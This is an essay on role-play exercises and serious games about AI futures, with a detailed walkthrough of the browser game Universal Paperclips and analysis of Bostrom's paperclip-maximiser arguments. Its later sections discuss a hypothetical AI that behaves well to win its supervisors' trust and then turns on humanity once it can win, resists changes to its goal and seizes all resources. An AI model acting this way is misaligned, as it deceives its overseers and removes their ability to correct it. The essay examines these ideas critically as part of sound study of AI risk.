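# Role-play exercises and serious games about AI futures, from Universal Paperclips to government crisis simulations

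## What role-plays, tabletop exercises and serious games are, and what they are used for

Games about AI futures let people act out how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive, and what governments, companies and the AI systems themselves might then do. Some bring together a dozen officials or researchers for an afternoon. Others, such as the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, need only one player and no organiser. They are all kinds of serious game, which people make or use for a purpose beyond entertainment, such as teaching, research or planning. Armies have played serious games for more than two centuries, and diplomats, companies and health services adopted them later.

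In a role-play, people play real or typical decision-makers and interact in character. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which participants respond to an unfolding scenario. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions about a conflict and face the simulated consequences. The labels overlap in practice. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Intelligence Rising, their game about states and companies competing to build advanced AI, as a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game and a wargame.

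They also sort such exercises by size. The smallest, the decision game, takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, and their answers usually don't affect what comes next. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play. A full-scale wargame can take months or even a year to plan and last more than a week, and it needs a staff of note-takers and referees.

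Edward Parson, an environmental policy scholar then at Harvard, drew the boundary differently in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996). He described participants in these exercises as both inquirers and objects of study. They investigate a problem with the designers, while the designers and the participants themselves observe how they go about it. The exercises therefore differ from psychology experiments, which lack the joint inquiry, and from committee meetings, which lack the observation.

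### How a turn runs

A small exercise on climate policy shows the parts of a role-play. In July 1995, 25 people from 16 countries met for three days at a research institute in Laxenburg, Austria. They formed four teams, which played the senior leadership of the European Union, Russia, China and the United States (Parson 1996, *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*).

The first day's scenario put them in March 2005. Climate diplomacy had stalled for almost ten years, and a major conference was coming up in St Petersburg. In the morning each team wrote a proposal of a page or two. The teams read each other's proposals over lunch, argued about them in a plenary session, and then spent the afternoon negotiating with whomever they liked. By evening each team had to hand in a statement of what the countries had agreed, if anything, and candid instructions to its own officials. The second day's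 scenario moved everyone to 2020, with a new conference and a new problem. They spent the third morning on the debrief, the discussion after play in which participants examine what happened and why.

Adjudication means deciding, between one scenario and the next, what the players' choices led to. Parson's exercise had little of it because the staff had written the 2020 scenario beforehand, though they kept the right to revise it after the first day. AI role-plays tend to rely on it much more. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early free-form games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated and took private and public actions. The facilitator, who runs the game and presents the scenario, then ruled on the results, sometimes using a random number generator, and announced the new state of the world. One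 three-player game in Cambridge ended with a scenario set in 2035, in which unemployment was 17.1%, someone had reportedly built human-level AI of doubtful safety, and 10,000 Chinese citizens were about to settle on Mars. The facilitator had determined the pace of technology and the effects of the policies the players chose.

Organisers can also adjudicate with dice, for example to decide whether a research project succeeds. Matrix games use a structured table to weigh an action by the resources behind it. Organisers who expect players to distrust the facilitator can appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Fixed rules make one play easier to compare with another, but they still contain the designer's beliefs about how the world works, and players may find those beliefs harder to notice when they are built into the rules.

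This is largely why designers insist on the debrief. In the debriefs after the games Avin and colleagues ran, players learned about any hidden events, judged how well they had served their role's goals, and recorded their disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. As outsiders, we think this seems a modest safeguard, since it works only when the players know enough to object.

### From Prussian officers to AI futures

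Avin and colleagues date the wargame to late 18th-century Prussia, where it was used to teach military strategy without the danger. Two sides fought over a defined territory on a board. The British army adopted wargaming in the late 19th century.

After the Second World War, analysts applied the method to nuclear crises. Much of the early thinking on nuclear deterrence was done at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In the 1950s, two of its divisions, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, ran competing games, both named the Cold War Game. The mathematicians left out the ethics of nuclear war because they wanted reproducible results, while the social scientists kept the ethics in and accepted less certain outcomes, according to *MAD COWs and Practical Wisdom* in War on the Rocks. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) places the games within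 a sharp dispute between the two divisions over how to study nuclear weapons.

Designers of AI games have also had to choose between free-form and structured play. Avin and colleagues found that their free-form role-plays were good for covering many scenarios, but varied so much that patterns were hard to identify. They then built a more structured version, partly to have a better chance of seeing regularities in what players did.

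That work goes back to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game that grew out of it, the three-player session "did not end well". It appears to be the first role-play about long-term AI futures. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey that first appeared in 2019, knew of no participatory workshops on the subject, only nearer-term ones on topics such as self-driving cars. Avin saw video games as a partial substitute. They let players try out different futures, but only within what the developers have built, whereas people in a role-play can invent moves that nobody planned for.

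### The dangers these games are about

Four terms recur in the AI games. An AI race is a competition to develop advanced AI first, in which a competitor that takes time for safety can lose its lead. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or to help a small group seize power. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and the fear is that a very capable one would pursue them relentlessly and harm humanity in the process. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

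### When a game suits the problem

Games take a lot of experts' time, so it matters which problems they are used for. Avin and colleagues take three conditions from Parson for choosing those problems: key outcomes should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options open to those parties should be ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

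One of Parson's examples is a US carbon tax, whose effects nobody can work out without considering how the oil-exporting countries would respond. An economist could project the reactions of thousands of firms in a market. But when the other parties are few and large, and choose strategically, the analyst has to work out how they think, and Parson thought that computer models were bad at this. Expert panels that report to governments have a different weakness. They will hesitate to speculate about what those governments might do, because somebody in the room will take offence.

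J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in *Role Playing* (2001) that the method is most useful when large changes are expected, because experts then have no similar experience to draw on. It also helps when the parties are in conflict, because experts are probably better at saying what rational opponents should do than what angry or stubborn ones will do.

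Avin and colleagues list all five conditions, and an AI race seems to meet every one. But Armstrong also said that role-play works best with few parties, ideally two, and the list omits this condition. With many parties, it is hard to match the game to the real situation. Armstrong's example is a university's mock party conventions, which picked the eventual US presidential nominee in eight of twelve elections, the same number as the opinion polls.

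This seems to conflict with Parson's "many organisations", but Armstrong and Parson had different aims, which can explain the tension. Armstrong wanted forecasts, whereas Parson explicitly excluded prediction from the goals of the climate exercise and wanted overlooked options and new ideas. By these criteria, a contest among two governments and half a dozen companies is a good subject for exploration but a doubtful one for forecasting.

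Bartels, a designer of national security games, offers a finer division by purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise four kinds of game that can inform policy:

- In a system exploration game, experts bring out their mental models of a problem and of how it may evolve.
- In an alternative conditions game, the designer changes the circumstances and compares the decisions. One might play the same AI crisis with and without a treaty between the United States and China.
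- In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current policy.
- In an evaluation game, somebody judges the players' actions against a standard of what they ought to do.

All four produce information for the people who run or commission the game. Teaching the players is a separate purpose, and the main one for Intelligence Rising.

### Revealing, predicting and teaching

Advocates of these games say they reveal possibilities, predict behaviour and teach. A game can do one of these well and fail at the others, so evidence for one claim should not count as evidence for the rest. The mixture of claims dates back to at least 1959, when RAND's Goldhamer and Speier listed education, testing strategies and discovering research problems among the benefits in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*.

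Games can **reveal** some of the possibilities that a player would not have thought of alone. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, observed that nobody can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him". Parson retells Schelling's example of a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. One military planner realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene.

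A single play was enough for that, since anyone could check the kerosene. So the evidence for this claim is an idea that was new to the participants and holds up outside the game. Parson warns that an apparent insight may be wrong, already well known, or a product of an arbitrary feature of the exercise. The same people might also have thought of it in an ordinary meeting. Parson believes that games do better than "mere speculation" by the same group, but he supports this with examples and has no comparison group.

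A single role-play is worth very little as a forecast. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another, and treats the share of sessions with a given outcome as its probability. If four sessions in five end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. To test the method, a researcher must compare such forecasts with real decisions that the players do not know about, and with the forecasts of rival methods. Researchers who use past events may favour surprising ones, which makes experts look worse at forecasting than they are.

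Parson's climate exercise shows how easily a lucky match between a scenario and later events could mislead. Its scenario for 2005, which Parson published in 1996, included a Kyoto Protocol signed in 1997 that many people then denounced as flawed. Diplomats had already scheduled a conference in Kyoto for 1997, so the match is less prescient than it looks. The same scenario had a new US administration taking office that year, when Bill Clinton actually began a second term. The designers wrote all of this as background, so none of it came from the players.

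Rubel (2019) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a war game can never be truly predictive, because thousands of small accidents shape real wars. He accepts, however, that a game can yield sound knowledge of cause and effect that helps people make better choices. Armstrong would presumably answer that a forecaster only needs to beat the alternatives. For most of the events in AI games, there are no real decisions yet to check predictions against, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of conflict.

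Players can enjoy a game without learning from it. Avin and colleagues report that most of their players wanted to play again, which is encouraging but doesn't show what they learned. Better evidence that a game teaches would come from testing players' knowledge and judgement before and after, comparing them with similar people who read a briefing instead, and testing again months later. The hardest part to show is transfer, which means using what was learned in a game to make decisions outside it.

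The lesson also has to be correct. *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (A Horse of Peas, 2007), a blog post, summarises a book chapter in which Parson doubted that games were a good way to instruct decision-makers about complex problems. Such teaching assumes that the designers have built something true and important into the game, and that the decision-makers do not understand the problem better than the designers. Vividness makes errors worse, because people place too much confidence in what they have lived through. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, rigged Japanese naval wargames helped mislead senior commanders into authorising the operation.

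Decision-makers can also disregard sound results. Armstrong cites a role-play about bombing North Vietnam in which high-ranking American officers found that a limited campaign would fail. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

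## How Universal Paperclips is played, from the first clip to the end of the universe

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game that Frank Lantz, director of the New York University Game Center, released on 9 October 2017. A single player acts as an AI whose job is to make paperclips, and can continue until the universe has no matter left. The code determines the outcome of every action, and anyone can read it in the browser. Almost everything on the screen is plain text, buttons and numbers.

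### A genre that began as a joke

The game is an incremental, or "clicker", game. The player makes a number go up, spends it on things that make it go up faster, and repeats. Two parodies came first, according to *2017*, a history of Lantz's game from 50 Years of Text Games. *Progress Quest* (2002) mocked fantasy role-playing games by playing itself. The user chose a hero and then watched it kill monsters and collect equipment. In *Cow Clicker* (2010), the games scholar Ian Bogost made fun of Facebook games by giving each player one cow to click every six hours. People kept playing both. Lantz told Bogost that he saw how to make *Cow Clicker* more fun, and Bogost replied that this would miss the point.

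In 2013 several browser games turned the joke into a formula, with players choosing between upgrades as new currencies and rules appeared at intervals. The mathematics paper *Cookie Clicker* (2018) reduces one of them, a game about baking cookies, to a rate of cookies per second and a list of items that raise it. The price of each item rises exponentially with the number already bought. Lantz's machines are mostly priced this way too. *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, a scholarly article that takes *Universal Paperclips* as its main case, describes the genre as putting the player in the role of a computer.

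Before making *Universal Paperclips*, Lantz had been director of game design at the studio behind *Diner Dash* and had founded Area/Code, a social game studio that Zynga bought in 2011, according to GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*. He started the project to teach himself the programming language JavaScript and expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. The theme came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Lantz's wife Hilary, a software designer, worked out the equations for the growth curves, and the game designer Bennett Foddy built the space battles.

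That October, Adam Rogers reported in Wired that 450,000 people had played the game in its first 11 days, most of them to the end. The total later reached two million. Lantz also made a paid version for phones, which the App Store lists at $1.99, with no advertisements or in-app purchases.

### Stage one: running a paperclip company

The game opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click turns an inch of wire into a clip. Clips start at 25 cents each, and the player can change the price. Clips sell faster when public demand is higher, and the player can increase demand by lowering the price or spending on marketing. Wire comes in spools whose cost moves up and down. Players who have collected the rules and prices on the Universal Paperclips Wiki advise buying wire below $20 a spool and never expecting it below $13. For about $5 the player can buy a first AutoClipper,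 a machine that makes one clip a second without clicking.

Players cannot go bankrupt. A player with no wire, no money and nothing to sell can choose to "Beg for More Wire", which uses up one unit of trust.

Trust, the most important resource in this stage, appears once the player has made 2,000 clips. It represents how much computing power the AI's human supervisors will allow it. The player puts each unit of trust into either a processor or a block of memory. Processors produce operations, and each block of memory can store 1,000 of them. The player spends operations on projects, which are one-off improvements such as "Improved AutoClippers" (750 operations for 25% more output from each machine). A player with 11 blocks of memory normally cannot get a project that requires 12,000 operations, however long they wait.

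When the memory is full, the idle processors generate creativity instead, provided the player has bought the project that allows it. Creativity pays for a different set of projects. The code sets its speed, for *p* processors, at

log₁₀(*p*) × *p*^1.1 + *p* − 1.

One processor produces no creativity. Doubling the processors from five to ten makes creativity accumulate about 2.7 times as fast, raising the rate from about 8.1 to 21.6. Players have to divide their trust between processors, which produce creativity, and memory, which they need for expensive projects.

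The player earns more trust at production milestones of 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips, and so on. Each milestone is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence, so later milestones are each about 62% higher than the last. The player therefore needs exponential growth in clips to keep earning trust at a steady pace.

### How growth stalls and starts again

Play in the middle of stage one is typical of the whole game. A player who owns 75 AutoClippers can spend 12,000 operations to unlock the MegaClipper, which makes 500 clips a second. The first costs $500. After that, a player who owns *A* MegaClippers pays $1,000 × 1.07^*A* for the next one, a formula that matches the price table on the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *MegaClippers* page. Each machine adds the same 500 clips a second, but from the third on, each costs 7% more than the one before.

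Suppose each clip sells for 4 cents, wire is free, and the player spends all MegaClipper income on more MegaClippers. Each machine then earns $20 a second. The table gives the cost of doubling the number of machines and the time it takes to earn that much. The last column applies after three upgrades that raise each machine's output from 500 clips a second to 1,375.

| MegaClippers | Cost of doubling | Time without upgrades | Time with upgrades |
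|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 | $343,000 | 7 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| 50 to 100 | $12 million | 2 hours | 43 minutes |
| 100 to 200 | $10.7 billion | 34 days | 12 days |

At first the investment compounds quickly, but by 50 machines it has slowed badly, because the price of each new machine grows exponentially while the output it adds stays the same. The three upgrades take 50,500 operations in all and no money, and they immediately raise the output of 50 machines from 25,000 clips a second to 68,750. To get the same increase by buying machines, the player would need 88 more, for about $162 million.

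The most expensive upgrade takes 19,500 operations, which require 20 blocks of memory to store. Adding memory takes trust, and at this point trust comes mainly from making clips. So the shortage moves from money to operations, then to memory, and then back to the clip count. The upgrades speed up growth, but within another hour or so the 7% rule slows it again. This calculation is simplified, since real sales depend on demand and the player also has AutoClippers. Still, at most of the game's plateaus, buying more of the same thing stops helping, and the player has to find whichever resource is now scarce.

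### Tournaments, investments and a hundred units of trust

Two more systems get the player past the money problem. The project "Algorithmic Trading" opens an investment engine, in which the player deposits cash, chooses low, medium or high risk, and waits. "Strategic Modeling" opens tournaments between simple strategies. In each round, two strategies choose between A and B, and the payoffs depend on both choices. One strategy always picks A, another copies the opponent's last choice (tit for tat), and a third, "Beat Last", picks whatever would have done best against that last choice. The player spends operations to run a tournament, backs one strategy, and earns a currency named yomi, a Japanese word for reading an opponent's mind. The wiki's contributors rank Beat Last as the best strategy to back and tit for tat as the worst of the seven the player can unlock.

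The player spends yomi to upgrade the investment engine. After a few upgrades, investment returns pay for the machines, and the company hardly needs its paperclip sales. The player can spend $1 million on a controlling interest in the main rival, Global Fasteners, and later $10 million and 3,000 yomi on a full monopoly.

The player also earns trust by doing things for people. The early projects are small: a limerick, the ability to understand human language, some mathematics about packing shapes together. Each brings one unit. After a project named "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" come four larger ones:

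- a cure for male baldness (20 units of trust)
- a cure for cancer (10)
- world peace (12)
- a solution to global warming (15)

Curing baldness earns twice as much trust as curing cancer. Later the player can give the supervisors money. The first "token of goodwill" costs $500,000, and the price doubles each time.

Stage one ends when the player releases the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The player first needs a project that uses sound frequencies to influence consumers, then 70,000 operations to develop the drones, and finally 100 units of trust to release them. One way to reach 100 is to start with the two units the game provides, earn 24 by making 196 million clips and 66 from projects, and get another nine from nine gifts costing $255.5 million in total. The sound-frequency project uses one unit, which leaves exactly 100. Releasing the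 drones uses all of them. By the wiki's estimate, a relaxed player finishes the stage in three to five hours and a practised one in under an hour.

### The dead end

Players also need enough memory to store 70,000 operations, and a design flaw has left some of them stuck. The game lets them put too much trust into processors, which they cannot normally exchange for memory afterwards. Lifehacker advised players to favour memory, despite the temptation to keep the two in balance.

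A player who reaches 100 units of trust with 50 processors and 50 blocks of memory can store 50,000 operations. Projects and gifts never raise trust above 100, so any more has to come from production milestones. To add ten blocks of memory, the player must have made about 24 billion clips in total, and to add twenty, about 3 trillion. With 200 fully upgraded MegaClippers, the first total would take roughly a day and the second roughly four months.

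Players can get round this. Quantum computing, another project, gives bursts of operations that can briefly exceed the memory limit, and some players manage the HypnoDrones with 60 or 65 blocks. A project called "Xavier Re-initialization" lets the player reallocate all their trust, but it uses 100,000 creativity. The wiki's page on trust warns against the mistake "in the strongest possible terms" and suggests cheating as a last resort.

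### Stage two: taking the Earth apart

After the player releases the HypnoDrones, money, customers and trust disappear from the game. The player then has to turn the remaining 6 octillion (6 × 10²⁷) grams of matter, about the mass of the Earth, into clips.

Production now has several steps. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones make it into wire, and factories make the wire into clips. A new technique lets the player build all these machines out of clips. A first drone takes a million clips, a first factory 100 million, a second factory a billion, and a third nine billion. Taking machines apart returns all the clips used to build them, so a player can rebuild the whole operation whenever the balance between machines is wrong.

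Drones and factories also need electricity. A solar farm supplies 50 megawatts, a drone uses one and a factory uses 200, so each factory needs four solar farms. On a screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games, 18 factories and 3,356 drones used 6,956 megawatts and 179 solar farms supplied 8,950, which matches these rules exactly. Too little power slows every machine. After a project named "Momentum", fully powered machines keep getting faster, and those on that screen were running at 757% of normal speed.

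Memory and processors no longer depend on trust. Once the player has 200 drones, a project lets them set a slider between "work" and "think". Drones that think produce "swarm gifts", and the player can exchange each gift for a processor or a block of memory. The code switches from trust to gifts when a variable named `humanFlag` is 0. A single drone has the status "Lonely" and produces no gifts, according to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Wire Drones* page. A swarm that goes on thinking after the matter has run out becomes bored, and the player has to use creativity to entertain it.

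For a long time the planet hardly shrinks. On the same screen the harvesters were collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second, and at that rate they would have needed about 39,000 years to finish. Upgrades then speed up the work. One project at 500 drones makes every drone 100 times as effective, and another at 5,000 drones makes them 1,000 times as effective. At 50,000 drones, a third project multiplies the output of every drone by ten for each drone the player adds. Factories have similar upgrades. With these upgrades, an attentive player can use up the rest of the Earth in minutes.

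To leave the planet, the player needs 120,000 operations, 5 octillion clips and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy. Many players get the last of the clips by dismantling solar farms and drones they no longer need.

### Stage three: probes, drift and war

The player now has the rest of the universe to convert and starts by launching probes by hand, at 100 quadrillion clips each. The probes copy themselves, explore, and build the drones and factories that turn newly found matter into clips.

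How well the probes do any of this depends on a limited budget of points called "probe trust". The player divides the points among speed, exploration, self-replication, protection from hazards, building factories, building each type of drone, and eventually combat. The player can spend yomi on more points, up to a maximum. If protection is too low, dust and radiation destroy probes faster than they can copy themselves. The wiki advises starting with six points on protection and at least four on replication, which leaves almost nothing for exploration until the swarm is large. The game multiplies speed by exploration, so later on it is better to divide points evenly between them. For example, three and three give a product of nine, while five and one give five.

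Some copies stop following the player's goal, which the game calls "value drift", and become enemies known as the Drifters. Each extra point of probe trust raises the rate of drift, and the player sees a warning about this in the message log. The Drifters begin to attack soon after their number reaches a million, and the player's probes have no defence until the player uses 150,000 operations on a combat project. After that, the player has to divide the same points between combat and the probes' other abilities.

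A later screen in the 50 Years of Text Games article shows that the player had launched 2,385 probes, which had 77.6 octillion descendants. Hazards had destroyed 8.8 octillion, 5.9 octillion had drifted, and 1.16 octillion had died in combat, which left 61.7 octillion. Together, the probes had explored less than 0.007% of the universe, but if the explored share keeps doubling, it needs only 14 more doublings to reach 100%.

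After a project that gives each battle a name, victories earn honor, which raises the maximum for probe trust. Each victory brings up to 200 honor, plus a bonus that grows by 10 with every consecutive win and returns to zero after a defeat. The player can also spend 50 nonillion clips (5 × 10³¹) on a monument to the fallen, which gives 50,000 honor. More honor lets the player assign more points to the probes, which makes them stronger but also produces more Drifters for them to fight. The player usually overcomes the Drifters by replicating and fighting until the swarm is secure, then moves points into speed and exploration and quickly covers the rest of the universe.

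### The offer and the two endings

When the player has explored the whole universe and turned all its matter into clips, a message arrives from the Emperor of Drift, the leader of the defeated probes, or Drifters. It comes as a series of free projects that the player clicks one by one, including "We speak to you from deep inside yourself." The Emperor points out that without matter the player has no purpose left, and offers exile in a new world where there is still work to do. In return, the Drifters would keep what remains of the current one.

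If the player accepts, the game begins again from the first clip, with a small advantage. Choosing "The Universe Next Door" raises demand for paperclips by 10%, and choosing "The Universe Within" generates creativity 10% faster. These bonuses accumulate with each restart. Many incremental games rely on such restarts to keep people playing indefinitely, and Lantz was wary of that. He wrote on the forum of TouchArcade, a mobile gaming site, that he had thought of more elaborate rewards but worried about losing sight of his original aim, which was to avoid making a "lifestyle" game that people play for weeks until they tire of it.

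If the player rejects the offer, value drift ends for good and the only material left is the AI's own equipment. The player dismantles the probes, then the drones, the factories and the strategy engine, and recovers a few clips or a little wire each time. The player then dismantles the quantum computing, after which they can no longer restart the game, and finally the processors and the memory.

The final count is 30 septendecillion clips, or 3 × 10⁵⁵, which JavaScript can store only approximately. Near that total, the values it can represent are about 5 × 10³⁹ apart, so adding one clip, or even a trillion, does not change the stored number. Nobody would notice this for most of the game, but the count has to slow down at the end and stop on the exact total, so Lantz wrote code that overwrites the digits on the screen one character at a time.

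## What Universal Paperclips shows about AI risk and what it leaves out

The game is based on a thought experiment, only a few lines long, in Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. One whose only goal was to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. This could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the AI's goals and the AI was powerful enough to carry them out anyway. Bostrom expected superintelligence to arrive sooner or later if it was feasible, and thought that building it with great care, as soon as possible, would probably keep the overall risk lowest.

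### Two theses and where they appear in the game

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later drew two general claims from examples like this one. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An AI could therefore be very intelligent in this sense and still want something that no sensible person would call reasonable.

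The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, defends it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips for that money. Yudkowsky infers that an agent could reason the same way without being paid, just because it wants paperclips.

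A player of *Universal Paperclips* is in much the same position as the people in this story, but is motivated by entertainment rather than money. Playing the game therefore supports the premise that someone can reason well about making paperclips, but not the further claim that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake, because no player does.

The other claim is instrumental convergence. Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He discusses five, and each has a rough counterpart in the game.

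| Useful for most goals | Counterpart in the game |
|---|---|
| Resources | Money and wire, then the Earth's matter, then the universe |
| Better technology | Projects that speed up machines, and probes that copy themselves |
| Greater intelligence | Processors and memory |
| Keeping the same final goal | The war against the Drifters |
| Survival | Protecting the probes from hazards and attack |

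The game matches Bostrom's argument least closely on survival, because the human supervisors never try to switch the AI off. But the ending does capture his often-missed point that an AI would try to survive only as long as surviving helped its goal. When the only matter left is the AI's own equipment, a player who wants more clips has to dismantle the AI. At that point, as Vice observed in its review, even the basic drives are no longer useful.

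The plot of stage one closely follows another of Bostrom's arguments. An AI with a harmful goal might behave well as long as doing so served that goal. Once it expected to do better by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour would take what he called a "sinister turn". In the game, the player cures cancer and brings about world peace to earn trust, then uses up all that trust to release the HypnoDrones.

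### Does being hooked on a game say anything about AI?

Lantz thinks that playing teaches something an essay cannot. He told Wired that any game, especially an addictive one, gives the player direct experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Players have no deeper reason to catch the ball or surround the king. Players' accounts support his claim as far as their own feelings go. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a 2017 critical essay on the game published by Rhizome, includes late-night texts from a friend of the writer, including one that reads "my eyes hurt".

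A player's compulsion is poor evidence about AI because it depends on curiosity, boredom and the pleasure of watching a number jump, and an AI need not have any of these. Bostrom makes a related complaint about the word "drives", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for the goals that most AI systems would share. The word suggests an inner pull that willpower might sometimes resist. Bostrom points out that most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one to stay out of trouble. An AI could likewise gather resources because they are useful, without feeling any urge to do so. A player who feels compelled to keep playing may therefore come away with too human a picture of AI.

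Playing Universal Paperclips weakens the common objection that a really intelligent AI would notice that paperclips are pointless and find something better to do. Players know that paperclips are pointless and still plan just as well. This evidence is limited, though, because players quit when they have had enough.

The Rhizome essay also questions how likely it is that an AI clever enough to seize the means of production would still misread what its creators intended. Yudkowsky answers that it need not misread anything. A paperclip maximiser could predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong, and still choose its actions by the number of clips that result. This seems right as a reply about what is possible, but it leaves open whether any realistic way of building an AI would produce a system that understood its makers so well while caring so little about what they intended.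 The game doesn't address that question, because the player starts with the goal already in place.

### The AI that waits until it can win

Yudkowsky played an early version and admitted losing some hours to it. He told Wired that the game takes narrative licence but shows a real understanding of AI. He particularly liked the HypnoDrones, which the AI builds but does not release until it is ready. "You just win," he said, without a long war against humanity, because the AI is too smart to start one it might lose.

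But players wait to attack because the game doesn't let them do it until they have enough trust. They can't attack early and lose, or finish the game by staying on good terms with humanity, so a player who dislikes the plan can only stop playing. The supervisors have no moves either, and can't take back trust they have given. Because the players never had a choice, their behaviour doesn't support Yudkowsky's view of how a superintelligence would behave, though he may be right.

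Instrumental convergence is a slightly better case. Players find out for themselves, often by getting stuck, that memory is more useful than another machine. But Lantz decided how useful each would be, so players are learning his rules. He also chose how fast the AI advances. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Vice's reviewer noticed that the game is full of plateaus and dead ends, "hardly the runaway exponential growth" that believers in such a leap expect. The game's pace isn't evidence for or against such a leap, since Lantz told Wired that he was looking for a certain rhythm.

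A game that tested these ideas would need supervisors who could refuse, inspect and retaliate, and a way to reach a high clip count without harming anyone. If most players still chose to attack, and timed it well, that would be worth knowing, but it would be evidence about people playing an AI. *Universal Paperclips* is a very good illustration of the theses for people new to them.

### Value drift and who the hero is

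In the game, value drift turns some of the player's probes into Drifters. More generally, the term means a gradual change in what an agent, or a whole society, ultimately wants.

Bostrom's argument seems at first to rule out such a change of goals. An agent that wants *X* will not willingly turn itself into one that wants *Y*, because then it would get less *X*. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. The argument applies equally to good goals, and in 2003 Bostrom took comfort in the thought that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately give up its friendliness. He has since listed exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that takes too much memory to store.

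The probes drift because the player makes enormous numbers of copies, gives them some independence, and loses control of a fraction of them. Gandhi can refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, but he can't guarantee his great-grandchildren's views. The player repeats the supervisors' mistake of trusting something they can't control.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, an essay written some years after the game's release, Lantz calls the player the villain. Humanity puts up almost no resistance, so the player's real opponents are the player's own offspring, the Drifters. He writes that if the game has heroes, they are the Drifters, who aren't especially good but are different and keep changing, while the player wants to fix one value forever. He adds that he isn't making a claim about morality. Stories need antagonists and games need conflict. The Drifters serve that need, which is a reason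 not to read their rebellion as a forecast.

The essay is mainly about the economist Robin Hanson, and in it Lantz paraphrases Hanson's recorded conversations on AI. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of change in general. Human attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have changed enormously, and would keep changing without AI. He expects AI systems to inherit a good deal from the people who make them, and their later descendants to grow strange, as ours would have anyway. When the AI researcher Katja Grace asks about the paperclip maximiser, Hanson (in Lantz's paraphrase) dismisses it as a "cartoonish extreme", because he can't imagine an evolutionary context that would favour it. He fears instead that people will coordinate to prevent change, and that civilisation will then stay in the solar system and slowly decay.

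Hanson's objection depends on there being many AIs, because competition can weed out an AI with a useless obsession only if it has rivals. Bostrom's scenario concerns a single system that has already outgrown every rival, so competition would have little effect on it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one AI could get so far ahead. Hanson also has less to say against a narrower worry, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts to him in another of the conversations. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him fear successors who fill the universe with something trivial, not successors who merely differ from us. Hanson concedes that such vast uniformity would be disappointing. Aaronson finds it hard to imagine a mind that is clever enough to take over the world and also uninteresting, and thinks the important question is which values people are likely to give the AIs they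 actually build.

### Would a paperclip AI dare to build a stronger one?

If humans can't be sure of controlling an AI more powerful than themselves, a paperclip AI should have the same worry about its own creations. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turns this thought into an economic model. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths *s* between 0 and 1, and a person of strength *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). An AI that wants strength *y* has to pay *c*(*y*) for it, so it chooses *y* to maximise

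∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The integral is what the AI can seize from everyone weaker than *y*. If each increase in strength up to 1 brings in more than it uses, the AI takes everything. Suppose people hold 10 units in total, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, and reaching strength *y* uses 4*y*² units. The AI then overpowers everybody and has 6 units left for paperclips. If reaching strength *y* uses 10*y*² units, the AI stops at *y* = 0.5, having seized 5 units and used 2.5.

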